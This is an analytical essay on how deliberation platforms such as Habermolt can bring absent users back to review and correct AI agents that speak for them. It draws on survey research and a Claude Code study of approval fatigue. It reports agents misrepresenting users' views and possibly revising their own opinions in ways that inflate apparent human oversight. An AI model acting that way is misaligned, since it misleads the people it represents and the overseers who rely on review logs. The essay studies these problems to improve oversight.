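# Designing review interfaces that bring people back to correct their AI agents

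## Agents that act for absent users, and how rarely users return

An agent is an AI system that writes, votes or acts on behalf of a particular person, its user. For example, it might answer the user's meeting invitations or state the user's opinion in a public consultation. Anything the agent produces in the user's name is an output, including opinions, rankings and actions. To avoid asking the user every time, the agent works out what the user thinks from a stored text called its memory.

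The agent's memory may be wrong or out of date, or the agent may misinterpret it. Either can lead to misrepresentation, where an output attributes to the user a view the user does not hold. The usual safeguard is review, in which the user looks at an output and decides whether it should stand. If it should not, the user can make a correction by changing the output or the memory. A user who is present while the agent works can do this immediately, but an absent user has to come back, and most of the designer's difficulty comes from that need to return.

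Deliberation platforms, which are websites that collect and combine many people's views on a question, make a good test case. Most need participants to read, write and return as the discussion develops, which restricts them to people with time to spare. Delegated deliberation eases that limit by having agents take part for absent users. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt, a public website for delegated deliberation, in 2026 during a research fellowship led by AI Safety South Africa. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site worked and reports measurements of how people used it.

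*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) reports a preregistered study (one with its analysis fixed in advance) in which 746 people had agents deliberate for them on AI policy. Most would rather have taken part themselves. Participants still rated the agents as useful and fair, and preferred them to a baseline in which people gave their input to a single AI model. On a scale where the baseline is 0 and direct participation is 100, the agents scored 68 for satisfaction and 82 for fairness. The case for agents therefore rests on discussions that the user would otherwise miss. Prabhu also found that agents had more influence on the resulting policy when they were instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative, so a user who sets up an agent carelessly and never checks it again can affect the result for other people.

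### How Habermolt works

A new user begins by talking to the agent. The developers instruct the underlying language model to keep the conversation casual, with short messages and one question at a time. When the user mentions something that matters to them, the model can call a function that saves it to memory. Nothing else from the conversation persists, so the agent initially decides what is recorded. The memory is a single free-text document, not tied to any topic, and the agent uses it in every deliberation it joins. Users can read and edit it. They can also connect their own agent, running on a separate agent program called OpenClaw. Such an agent may use a different model and a different way of turning an interview into a memory.

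Mistakes can enter at this first stage, before the agent has published anything. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a July 2026 Cooperative AI Foundation post by Low and Duys, gives the example of a deliberation on banning social media for under-15s. A parent leans towards a ban when asked how much they worry about children's mental health online, but against one when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent picks the question, so the view recorded in its memory depends on that choice.

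The user then sets a schedule, which the developers call a heartbeat. At each heartbeat, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. On the launch page, Product Hunt's *Habermolt*, the founders said that once the user turns on the heartbeat, the agent takes part without the user having to do anything. Users need not know about most of the deliberations their agents join. They can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, after first answering an in-depth interview on the topic. Opinions that followed these interviews were less alike than those agents wrote alone.

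When the agent joins a deliberation, it submits an opinion of two to four sentences. The developers instruct it to state the user's position first, as a clear claim, and then give the strongest reason. It may not hedge or present both sides. If the memory gives no clear signal on the topic, the agent should write that it has no clear position. These rules are meant to prevent balanced summaries that could belong to anyone. They are a drawback for users who have mixed views, because an agent that finds some signal in the memory has to turn it into a firm view.

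The agents also produce the collective result. Each agent can read all the opinions in the deliberation and, if it judges that an important position is missing, may propose a candidate statement, a text meant to express a position the group could share. Every agent then ranks all the candidates from best to worst. The platform combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks a winner based on which candidate the majority prefers in each pair. If one candidate beats every other, it always wins. The winner is the group's consensus statement for the time being.

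A Habermolt deliberation has no rounds and no automatic end, so its result is provisional. New agents and candidate statements keep arriving, and the Schulze method, as the platform uses it, needs a complete ranking from every agent. The platform therefore places each new candidate in the middle of every existing ranking. An agent that had ranked four statements now has five, with the new one third. The agent can move it up or down at a later heartbeat, but until then, part of the user's recorded vote is a placeholder that neither the user nor the agent chose. The platform recomputes the winner after each such change. Low and colleagues call this arrangement lazy consensus, because the result reflects the current state of all the agents without requiring any two participants to be present at the same time.

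Habermolt users can change everything their agents have made, including the memory, the opinions, the rankings and the candidate statements. In the Habermas Machine, an earlier AI mediator that drafts group statements from opinions people write themselves, participants cannot change a contribution after submitting it within a round. On Habermolt, a user can at any time edit a submitted opinion, ask the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it, and the platform then recomputes the winner. To bring users to the page where they can make these changes, Habermolt emails each of them once a week about one recent action by their agent, with a direct link. A second language model chooses the action by scoring how likely each one is to misrepresent the user.

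### Eight users out of ninety-one

When Low and colleagues wrote their paper, dated May 2026, the platform held 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 opinions per agent. A weekly email that presents one action would take more than three months to cover 15 opinions, and in the meantime the agent would keep producing opinions, rankings and candidate statements.

The central finding is that, of the 91 users who had submitted at least one opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only eight (just under 9%) had ever revised an opinion. The group is small, so the percentage is rough, but it leaves little doubt that most users had never used the correction tools on an opinion.

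A second number in the paper fits badly with this one. In a footnote, Low and colleagues report that 82% of opinions were never revised, which they present as the same pattern at the level of single contributions. But this implies that 18% were revised. If the percentage covers all 2,404 opinions, that is about 430 revised opinions, or more than 50 for each of the eight users, which is hard to believe on a platform where revision is rare. The paper does not explain who else made revisions.

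The agents themselves may have made some of the changes. The developers' heartbeat instructions, reprinted in the paper's appendix, give the agent a tool for updating opinions it has already submitted and let the model decide which ones need it. The owners of OpenClaw agents may also account for some of the changes, since the count of 91 excludes them. Low and colleagues draw neither inference, and nothing they publish would confirm either one. Who made the changes matters to designers, because a platform that logs an agent's revisions of its own work together with users' corrections will seem to have more human oversight than it has.

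Some users apparently came back to review their agents' work and changed nothing. Over 22 days, the researchers logged 48 actions on the review tools by 13 users of hosted agents, counting manual edits, requests that the agent rewrite the text, and approvals. Only eight users had ever revised an opinion, so at least five of the 13 must have done something else, presumably approving what they saw. A count of revisions therefore misses some of the people who reviewed. The researchers had also sent a one-time email asking people to review risky outputs, which influenced some of this activity, so it is unclear how many users would have come back unprompted.

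### Why a low revision rate is hard to read

The evidence does not favour the view that the rate was only 9% because the agents had written what their users would have written. The few users who made corrections found real faults, such as views stated too strongly. The opinions that agents wrote alone were also similar to one another, which suggests that they reflected the language model's own habits.

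Research on simulated citizens provides indirect evidence for the same conclusion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) re-created a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 agents from the survey records of actual respondents, gave them short summaries of both sides' arguments, and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or the way those opinions later changed. These agents had only their respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party to go on. A Habermolt agent has at least interviewed its user, so it may well do better. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that an agent is accurate merely because nobody has complained.

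A simpler possibility is that the users never came back. Someone who tries a new website, answers an interview, turns on the heartbeat and forgets about it will never revise anything, however badly the agent speaks for them. Low and colleagues report how many users revised an opinion, but not how many opened the weekly email or visited the page it linked to, so we can't tell users who never returned from those who returned and were content.

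Low and Duys lean towards indifference as the reason users rarely return. In the Cooperative AI Foundation post, they argue that people don't bother to check an agent if the outcome of the deliberation won't change anything. The questions open on Habermolt at its launch included AI adoption and whether democracy was a mistake, neither of which a website can settle. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, which would require a comparison with deliberations whose results bind someone. Interest also clearly varies between users. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Supercooperation’*, an account of a workshop held in Seoul in July 2026, one of the platform's most active users was Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former minister of digital affairs, who probably had a stronger professional reason to check in than most users.

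Users may also look at what the agent wrote and wrongly conclude that it represents their views. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the United Kingdom to build agents that would express their preferences about household energy. Each participant filled in a background survey, from which a language model drafted a description of them. In an interview scheduled for an hour, they corrected the description, tried the agent on three scenarios and refined it where its answers were off. The participants and their agents then separately answered questions about new scenarios so that Fell could compare their answers.

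Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but the agents' answers matched their own much less closely than those ratings suggested. Some agents matched their users in direction on every scenario, while others almost never did. The agents never chose a neutral answer, though people sometimes did. On a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available, whenever an agent and its user disagreed about direction, the agent was in favour and the user was against. None of the participants saw these results, and they judged their agents by the interview, where they had mostly watched the answers improve.

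Fell's explanation is that helping to build an agent increases people's trust in it faster than it improves the agent's accuracy. People tend to accept general statements as personal when they are presented that way, and they want something they helped make to turn out well. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds to match it, which makes it harder to say when an agent was wrong. Fell points out that people rarely hold settled views on unfamiliar topics, so their later answers are not a fixed standard for judging the agent. The sample is also too small to give an error rate. But the agents erred in similar directions, which no single user could see. A Habermolt user who has answered an interview and edited a memory has done something close to what Fell's participants did, and may well approve an opinion that is not theirs.

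The figure of eight in 91 is compatible with any mixture of these four readings, which call for different remedies. If agents are accurate, the designer can leave the page alone. Absent users need a reminder. A better-timed email will do little for indifferent users, who need a reason to care. Users who trust the agent too much need a page that helps them notice errors.

### Why revision came to matter most

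Low and Duys say they designed revision as an afterthought but came to see it as the part they should care about most. They now think getting people to return at all is at least as hard as representing individuals or combining their views faithfully.

Their argument starts from the difference between delegated deliberation and simulation. Companies already build digital twins, models that predict what individuals or whole populations would say. The people being modelled cannot see the predictions or object to them. A Habermolt user can do both, which is most of what makes the agent a representative. If the user never does so, the difference is only theoretical. The agent's opinions then come to reflect the company that trained the underlying model, and agents that share a model drift in the same direction. The result would look like broad participation but involve little of it. Even an agent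 that started with a perfect memory of its user's views would eventually have this problem, because people change their minds and the memory stays the same unless somebody updates it.

Low and colleagues also aim to reduce the need for correction in the first place. An agent that could tell whether it had a real basis for speaking or was only guessing would stay silent more often and leave less to review. This is sensible, and probably easier than winning back users' attention, but it cannot replace review. Although an agent can detect that its memory contains nothing about nuclear power, it has a much harder time detecting that its user held a view on the subject in March and dropped it in June.

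### Approving beforehand and correcting afterwards

Much of what designers know about overseeing agents comes from systems in which the user is present and approves each action before it happens. For example, when a coding agent asks permission to run a command, the programmer is at the keyboard and the agent waits for an answer. At the outset, Fell's participants all wanted an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission, although some could imagine granting it more independence as it earned their trust.

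In politics, too, people can approve an AI's work before it is submitted. Team Mirai, a Japanese party founded in 2025 that won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, lets citizens describe a problem to a chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a policy proposal. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation workshop account, the party receives the AI's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience.

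The two arrangements differ in what happens when a user doesn't respond. If a citizen ignores Team Mirai's summary, the party never receives it. If a Habermolt user ignores the weekly email, the opinion stays up and the ranking continues to count towards the winner, so any errors remain in the user's name. Team Mirai's safeguard means it can hear only from citizens who are there to confirm, a limit that delegated deliberation is meant to remove. A platform could prevent unreviewed errors by requiring approval for every output, but its users would then have to attend to each deliberation their agents joined.

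When an agent asks for approval before acting, the user is already there, so the designer's main worry is whether they read the request properly. Correcting the agent afterwards requires more from the user. First, something must interrupt whatever else they are doing and bring them back. They must then read the output closely enough to compare it with what they think, which Fell's results suggest is harder than it sounds. Finally, they must make a correction that takes effect. If any of these steps fails, the misrepresentation remains.

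A hypothetical example shows why it helps to consider returning, noticing an error and correcting it separately. Suppose that 100 agents have each misrepresented their user. On one platform, ten users return, nine of them notice the error, and all nine correct it. On another, ninety return, but only eighteen notice the error, and half of those give up before they finish the edit. Both platforms record nine revisions, close to Habermolt's rate. The first platform needs better reminders, but another email would gain the second almost nothing because most of its users already return.

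A correction must also take effect, because a user can return, notice the fault and edit the text, yet leave most of the errors in place. When a Habermolt user corrects the agent's memory, the agent uses the new version in whatever it writes afterwards, but the platform does not update opinions the agent has already submitted in similar deliberations. If the same mistaken belief shaped six of those opinions, the user has to find and revise all six by hand. A more active agent is likely to have submitted more opinions that need correcting.

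## How much a deliberation platform can ask before answers get worse

A platform can give an agent more information by asking its user more questions, and it can catch more of the agent's mistakes by asking the user to check more outputs. The review burden, meaning the time and attention that reviewing takes, adds to the time and effort of setting up the agent. Up to a point, the extra answers improve data quality, which is how accurately the collected answers and corrections reflect what users think. Past that point, some people leave, others answer carelessly, and the platform may get less information than if it had asked for less. The most useful evidence on where that point lies comes from surveys and from platforms where people take part themselves.

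### What existing platforms ask of people

Polis, an open-source platform that several governments have used for public consultations, gives participants small tasks. They read short comments by other participants and agree or disagree with each one. They can also add comments, but nobody has to read the whole collection. In a Polis discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on 10.57 of them, or about 5% (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022, *Representation with Incomplete Votes*).

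The website All Our Ideas hosts wiki surveys, in which visitors see two ideas, choose the better one, and continue with new pairs for as long as they like. They can also add ideas for later visitors to judge. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) calls this design greedy because it takes as much or as little as each person will give. When the New York City mayor's office used a wiki survey to collect ideas for its sustainability plan, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses in about four months, an average of 22 each. Some people gave far more, and many gave only a handful. If the site had kept only the first ten responses from each person and excluded everyone who gave fewer, it would have lost about 75% of the data.

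The drawback is that people who answer more often have more influence on the score All Our Ideas shows its visitors. The score weights every response equally, so someone who answers 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who answers once. Salganik and Levy's fuller analysis avoids this by estimating each person's preferences separately and then averaging over people. But the estimate for someone who answered only twice comes mostly from other people's responses. The analysis gives that person equal weight by assuming that they resemble the other respondents, which may be wrong.

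The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, requires much more of participants. They write an opinion, rank the group statements that the AI drafts, criticise the winning statement, rank the revised versions, and choose between the original winner and the revised one. A single question takes about 15 minutes, so the 15 or so discussions that an average Habermolt agent has joined would take a person nearly four hours. But the process also collects reasons and objections in people's own words, which a Polis vote can't convey.

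On Habermolt, the agent does the work that would tire a person, including ranking every candidate statement. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) points out that people can reasonably be expected to rank everything only if there are few candidates and they have strong opinions, and that real voters often leave ballots incomplete. An agent will fill in the whole ballot regardless, so the limit becomes how much users will check rather than how much they will answer. A ranking of 40 statements implies 780 pairwise comparisons, and a user who reads only the top three will not notice a statement they detest in eleventh place.

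### What more votes per person buy

Suppose a platform shows each of 1,000 people a random selection of its 200 statements. Each statement gets about 150 votes if everyone votes on 30 statements, and about 50 if everyone votes on 10. For a statement that half the population supports, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), where *n* is the number of votes on that statement. The margin is therefore about 8 percentage points with 150 votes and 14 with 50. Tripling the number of votes each person casts cuts the margin by only about 42%, because precision improves with the square root of the number of votes.

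A margin of 14 points is narrow enough to show that a statement with 80% support is popular, but too wide to distinguish a statement at 55% from one at 45%. With 200 statements, about ten of the estimates will fall outside their margins by chance, so the top-ranked statement is probably there partly because of luck.

These margins depend on random assignment. The statements a person sees must be chosen independently of that person's views, and the voters must be a representative sample of the people whose views the platform is meant to measure. Polis and similar platforms can randomize the statements in software, but they have much less control over who votes.

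Knowing how popular each comment is may still not be enough to choose which ones to display. Halpern and colleagues point out that the main list on Polis shows the comments with the most support among the people who saw them. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% agree with another, the list will contain only comments from the first set. They therefore treat choosing comments as electing a committee and require the result to satisfy "justified representation". If the list has *k* places, any group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the voters and agrees on at least one comment must include someone who approves of a comment on the list. With five places and 1,000 voters, this applies to every such group of at least 200 people.

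The condition is weak, since one satisfied member is enough, yet vote totals can't guarantee it. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with three comments competing for two places on a list. Half the voters approve only of comment A, and the other half approve only of B and C. All three comments tie at 50% support, but a list of B and C includes nothing that half the voters approve of. The platform can learn that B and C have the same supporters only from people who voted on at least two of the three comments.

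Longer contributions are more valuable than the margins of error suggest, because tripling the votes each person casts gives nearly ten times as much information about which opinions go together. A person who casts 10 votes covers 45 pairs of statements, while a person who casts 30 covers 435. There are 19,900 possible pairs among 200 statements, so with 1,000 people the platform would have on average about two observations of each pair in the first case and about 22 in the second.

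Even so, Halpern and colleagues prove that if a platform decides before voting begins who will see which comments, then for some list lengths, the number of voters it needs for a good chance of meeting the condition grows at least as fast as *m*¹¹, where *m* is the number of comments. At that rate, doubling the number of comments multiplies the number of voters needed by 2,048. This happens because, in harder versions of the example, the difference appears only in larger combinations of comments, and it isn't known beforehand which combinations matter.

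Their alternative is to let earlier votes determine which comments later voters see. The algorithm keeps a provisional list of *k* comments and shows each new voter the whole list, plus some comments from outside it. It uses the votes to estimate how much each outside comment would add for people whom the list serves badly. It then adds the best one, removes the comment that matters least, and repeats until no addition would help much. For a fixed list length, the number of voters needed grows roughly as *m* log *m*, where *m* is the total number of comments, so doubling the comments slightly more than doubles the voters needed.

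The procedure also sets a minimum for how much to ask. Each voter must judge more than *k* comments, because the first *k* votes go to comments on the provisional list and only the rest test new ones. With a list of five, a person who casts 10 votes tests five new comments, and a person who casts 30 tests 25. A designer who wants a short list can therefore ask less of each person.

The proof shows how the number of voters needed grows, but it doesn't give a practical target. For 200 comments, a list of five, 20 votes per person and 95% certainty, the paper's formula requires up to about four billion voters. The formula has to cover the worst possible pattern of opinion, and real opinions are easier to work with. Halpern and colleagues tested their methods on 13 Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 voters, each casting 20 votes. A refined version, which reused old votes and showed promising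 comments more often, passed a strict test of fair representation in 83% of cases. Choosing the most popular comments passed the same test in 62% of cases, even with everyone's vote on every comment.

To run those tests, the researchers had to fill in most of the votes with predictions because the real ones were missing. They also assumed that everybody would cast 20 votes, nearly twice the average in the Taiwanese discussion. The method cannot guarantee fair treatment for comments that arrive late, which is a problem for an open-ended platform such as Habermolt.

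### What longer and more frequent questioning costs

People may respond to a heavier request by refusing to start, skipping questions, or leaving before the end. Psychologists who use experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, record all three. They prompt participants by phone, often several times a day, to answer short questionnaires about what they are doing or feeling. This resembles how a platform might repeatedly send its users small requests.

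*Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Drexl, Ralisa and colleagues, 2025) pooled 285 samples with 17,441 children and adolescents. On average, 67% of those approached agreed to take part, participants answered 72% of their prompts, and 97% stayed until the end. Multiplying the first two figures suggests that researchers receive fewer than half the answers they would get if everyone they approached joined and answered every prompt. This estimate is rough because different studies contributed to each average.

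Fewer people agreed to take part when studies had more questions, and the number of questions accounted for about a fifth of the variation in acceptance between studies. Much of the harm from a long questionnaire may therefore come from people declining to take part, and those people never appear in the data. Longer studies also lost a larger share of their participants, though this effect was weaker.

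Web surveys show a similar effect at the start. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that a questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and varied the order of the questions. Fewer people took part when the announced time was longer. Revilla and Hoehne (2020), describing that experiment in a later study of survey length, report that people also skipped more of the questions near the end and gave shorter answers to the open-ended ones. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, notes that several studies found no relationship between length and participation when the invitation didn't mention length. A platform still has reason to state the length, because someone who expects two minutes of review and finds twenty can close the page and may ignore the next invitation.

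The effect of length can be small. *Surely Shorter is Better* reports a 2021 experiment in Austria that compared a 50-minute version of the European Social Survey with a 35-minute one. The shorter version's response rate was slightly but significantly higher. Both versions are far longer than anything a deliberation platform would ask in one sitting, so people put off by length may have declined either one. Still, the result suggests that removing a few questions from a long interview will bring back few of the people who left.

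A designer can also divide the same number of questions into more sittings. Eisele, Vachon and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Sampling Frequency and Questionnaire Length on Perceived Burden, Compliance*, tested length and frequency separately by randomly assigning 163 students to questionnaires of 30 or 60 items and to three, six or nine prompts a day. The longer questionnaire increased the burden and reduced both the quantity and the quality of the data, but more frequent prompts had none of these effects.

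Another experiment supports this only in part. In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, people who received more prompts reported a higher burden, averaging 2.56 against 2.01, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations. But they answered 68% of their prompts, compared with 71% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate study, the researchers found that a longer questionnaire did not reduce the number of answers but made each person's answers vary less from one occasion to the next. A platform that counted only completed questionnaires would miss that loss.

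Both experiments suggest that people tolerate frequent short requests fairly well, at least for a while. Comparisons across studies are less clear. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* found no significant relationship between the share of prompts answered and the number of prompts, number of questions or length of the study. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research Among Adolescents* found differences by prompting frequency, but they disappeared when the number of prompts was treated as a continuous variable. Such comparisons are weak evidence either way, because researchers who plan a demanding schedule have good reason to recruit more committed participants or pay them better, which would hide the schedule's effect on compliance. Random assignment in the two experiments removes that problem.

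An agent may represent its user for years, but experiments that last a week or two cannot show what happens over months. In *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, Howard and Lamb (2023) sent 182 surveys to each of 196 students, about 13 a week. The share answered fell gradually from 88.9% to 70%. It fell faster among students who answered less overall, so a growing share of the responses came from the most diligent participants. A deliberation platform would probably get less than 70%, because its users have not enrolled in a study and no researcher follows up on missed answers.

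People who keep answering may also pay less attention. In *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) examined data from 706 adults who received up to 42 prompts in a week. Their response times fell by 32% over the week, with most of the drop in the first nine prompts. Practice could explain much of this, since people read familiar questions faster. But in another study that Stone and colleagues describe, the share of extremely fast answers, a common sign of carelessness, rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts. Participants in a third study, which lasted many months, said in interviews they coped with the burden by answering quickly.

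### When the people who leave differ from those who stay

Carelessness is the first of these drawbacks to add to the earlier example. Suppose that 70% of people support a statement and that careless voters choose at random. The expected result is 69.4% if 3% of votes are careless and 68.4% if 8% are. This one-point loss is small compared with the improvement in the margin of error from 14 points to 8. However, very fast answers are only the most obvious kind of carelessness, and people who stop reading may agree with everything, which does more harm than random voting. Still, an increase of the size that Stone and colleagues describe would not justify asking for 10 votes instead of 30.

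Drop-out also does limited harm when everyone is equally likely to leave. If only 333 of 1,000 people complete a request for 30 votes and the rest contribute nothing, the platform still gets about as many votes as it would if all 1,000 completed a request for 10. If those 333 are a random third of the group, the platform's estimates are no less precise, and its operators can learn more about which opinions go together.

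Uneven drop-out is a much bigger problem. Suppose half of the 1,000 people care a lot about the topic and half care a little. A statement has 70% support in the first half and 40% in the second, so its true support is 55%. When the platform asks each person for 10 votes, everybody finishes, and the estimate is centred on 55% with a margin of 14 points. When it asks for 30, all the keen people finish but only 100 of the others do. That leaves 600 participants and about 90 votes per statement. The margin narrows to about 10 points, but the estimate is now centred on 65%.

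The extra votes made the result look more precise while moving it ten points away from the truth. More participants make this worse. With 10,000 people and the same pattern of drop-out, the margin of error shrinks to about 3 points around 65%, and the correct answer falls well outside it. Assigning statements at random does not help, because it balances the statements among the people who remain but cannot replace those who left.

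If the platform has a record of who left, it can give the remaining casual participants more weight. In the example, each of the 100 who stayed would stand for five people. This brings the estimate back to 55%, provided that those who stayed think like those who left. The weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because only about 15 of the 90 votes on each statement come from casual participants, and half the result would then depend on those 15. Often the platform can't make this correction because it has no record of how interested people were before they left.

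A greedy design, which accepts however many answers each person chooses to give, reduces the problem at its source. If casual participants can stop after five votes and have all five count, the platform keeps at least some evidence of what they think. The platform should shuffle the statements separately for each person, so that the last ones are not judged only by enthusiasts. All Our Ideas also shows pairs with few responses more often, which helps new ideas catch up. Salganik and Levy warn against choosing questions purely for their statistical value. A very informative comparison may be unpleasant to answer, and if it makes people leave sooner, the platform collects less information from each person even though each response is more informative.

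Drop-out is harder to see on a platform with agents. A Habermolt agent carries on without its user, so the count of active agents stays the same even when fewer users have recently said what they think.

### Whether asking one user more makes the agent more accurate

The extra questions discussed so far were used to measure a group, but an agent also needs them to represent one person. Habermolt offers some evidence on what they add. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were when agents wrote autonomously, from memory alone, and when they first interviewed the user about the topic. They converted each text into a list of numbers and used cosine similarity to measure how closely two lists point in the same direction. A score of 1 means the same direction, and lower scores mean the texts have less in common.

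Autonomous opinions were more alike (mean similarity 0.745 across 766 opinions) than opinions that followed a topic interview (0.649 across 33). In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 autonomous opinions in a deliberation began with "Technical safety governance is", although almost all of the agents had a substantial memory. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves were just as uniform (0.747 across 107). Those agents presumably ran on a wider range of models, which suggests that the sameness is not specific to the model Habermolt uses.

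Diversity is only a proxy for accuracy, so more diverse opinions don't show that interviews make agents more accurate. People sometimes agree, and then accurate opinions should be similar. An agent that invented eccentric views for its user would also raise the diversity score. If the platform shuffled the 33 interview-based opinions among their users within each deliberation, the mean similarity would stay at exactly 0.649, but many users would have somebody else's opinion under their name. Low and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect. High similarity can still be a reason for suspicion, because 36 people are unlikely to have independently arrived at the same opening phrase.

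The interviewed users may also have been different to begin with. Low and colleagues argue that such differences could not explain a marked gap by themselves, but their comparison doesn't rule this out. The interviewed users had picked a topic themselves and were willing to spend time on it, so they probably hold more distinctive views than someone whose agent joined on its own initiative. The 33 opinions may also come disproportionately from questions that divide people. A fair test would be to interview randomly chosen users within the same deliberation and then compare each agent's opinion with one the user had written independently.

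A second result suggests that giving an agent more information does not always help. Across 772 autonomous opinions, agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were slightly more similar to the others (a correlation of +0.15), although Low and colleagues had expected them to be more distinctive. The relationship is weak, and people whose agents have long memories may be a narrower group. But the result gives designers no reason to lengthen the general interview in the hope of representing users better. A user can tell an agent a great deal about housing and family life without giving it any basis for an opinion on AI governance.

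If the topic interview does help, it is because its questions cover the subject the agent is about to discuss. But a user whose agent joins 15 deliberations would need 15 interviews, which would take up much of the time that delegation was supposed to save. The Habermolt figures and the survey experiments suggest the same compromise, in which the platform keeps the general interview short and asks a few questions at a time about the topics where the agent has the least information.

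## Choosing which outputs the user should review

An agent that has joined 15 deliberations has written 15 opinions and filled in 15 rankings. Checking all of them would use up most of the time that the user saves by delegating. People also get worse at noticing bad items when they see many in a row, so showing fewer outputs makes the user more likely to read each one properly.

### What happens when people must approve everything

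In manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for its work.

Most commands are routine, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people would notice a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about the permission prompts. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused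 the command. Auto mode, in which a language model decides whether each action may go ahead, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers also did worse as their sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many similar requests for approval, would produce this kind of drop. It may not explain the whole drop, since people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and the late group may contain more testers who were never reading closely. Fatigue also can't explain why five out of six testers missed the command before they had seen many prompts, so a shorter list would fix only part of the problem.

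There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the post that announced it as the new default. The testers were not working on their own projects and lost nothing if a command destroyed the files, whereas a programmer with a week's work at stake might read more carefully. The test also used the kind of commands that auto mode is built to stop.

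Anthropic's second comparison used sessions of real work that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a language model graded the harm.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and the tester study suggests that people read carefully less often than they think. One interviewee said they had seen so many similar requests that they stopped caring.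 Another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they look harder at requests they didn't expect. They already use harm and surprise to choose what to check closely. Users have less to guide them when reviewing opinions. They can tell what a deletion command does by reading it, but a sentence that misstates their view on school funding looks much like one that gets it right.

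Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may come from tiredness or a deadline. On a deliberation platform, an agent that treated every approval as confirmation of its memory would become more confident in its mistakes whenever a tired user approved them.

### Weighing each item against the attention it costs

A designer who can't show everything needs a rule for what to show. A simple one compares what the user stands to gain from seeing an item with what looking at it costs. Let *p* be the chance that an output misrepresents the user, *L* the harm if the error stands, *d*(*k*) the chance that the user catches the error when the item is in position *k* on the list, and *c* the cost of the attention it takes. The platform should show the item in position *k* if

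*p* × *L* × *d*(*k*) > *c*

Harm and attention have to be measured in the same unit for the rule to work. If that unit is minutes, *L* is the time the user would give up to avoid leaving the error uncorrected. The rule also assumes that users correct the errors they catch.

Take three outputs with *p* × *L* of 3, 1 and 0.1. The first might be an opinion with a 30% chance of containing an error that the user would spend ten minutes to avoid. Suppose the user catches 80% of errors in the first position, 60% in the second and 50% in the third, and that reading an item costs 0.2 minutes. These numbers are invented. The net values are:

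- 3 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 2.2
- 1 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4
- 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.15

The platform should show the first two and leave out the third.

In this example, the order matters more than the cut-off. Swapping the first two items lowers the total benefit by 0.4, from 3.0 to 2.6, while adding the third item lowers it by only 0.15. If the chance of catching an error depends only on position and decreases down the list, descending order of *p* × *L* is always best.

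The catch rates in the example are optimistic. At the 17% that Anthropic's testers achieved early in a session, the worst item is still worth showing (3 × 0.17 = 0.51, above the 0.2 needed to justify a review), but the second is not (0.17). At the 5% they achieved after 50 prompts, even the worst item is not worth showing (0.15). Under this rule, designers would show fewer items to people who review badly, because each review catches less. It is better to raise the catch rate through the layout of each item, which a later section covers. Users may review opinions better than the testers reviewed commands, since they need no technical knowledge to recognise their own views. But Fell's participants overrated their agents, which is a reason not to count on this.

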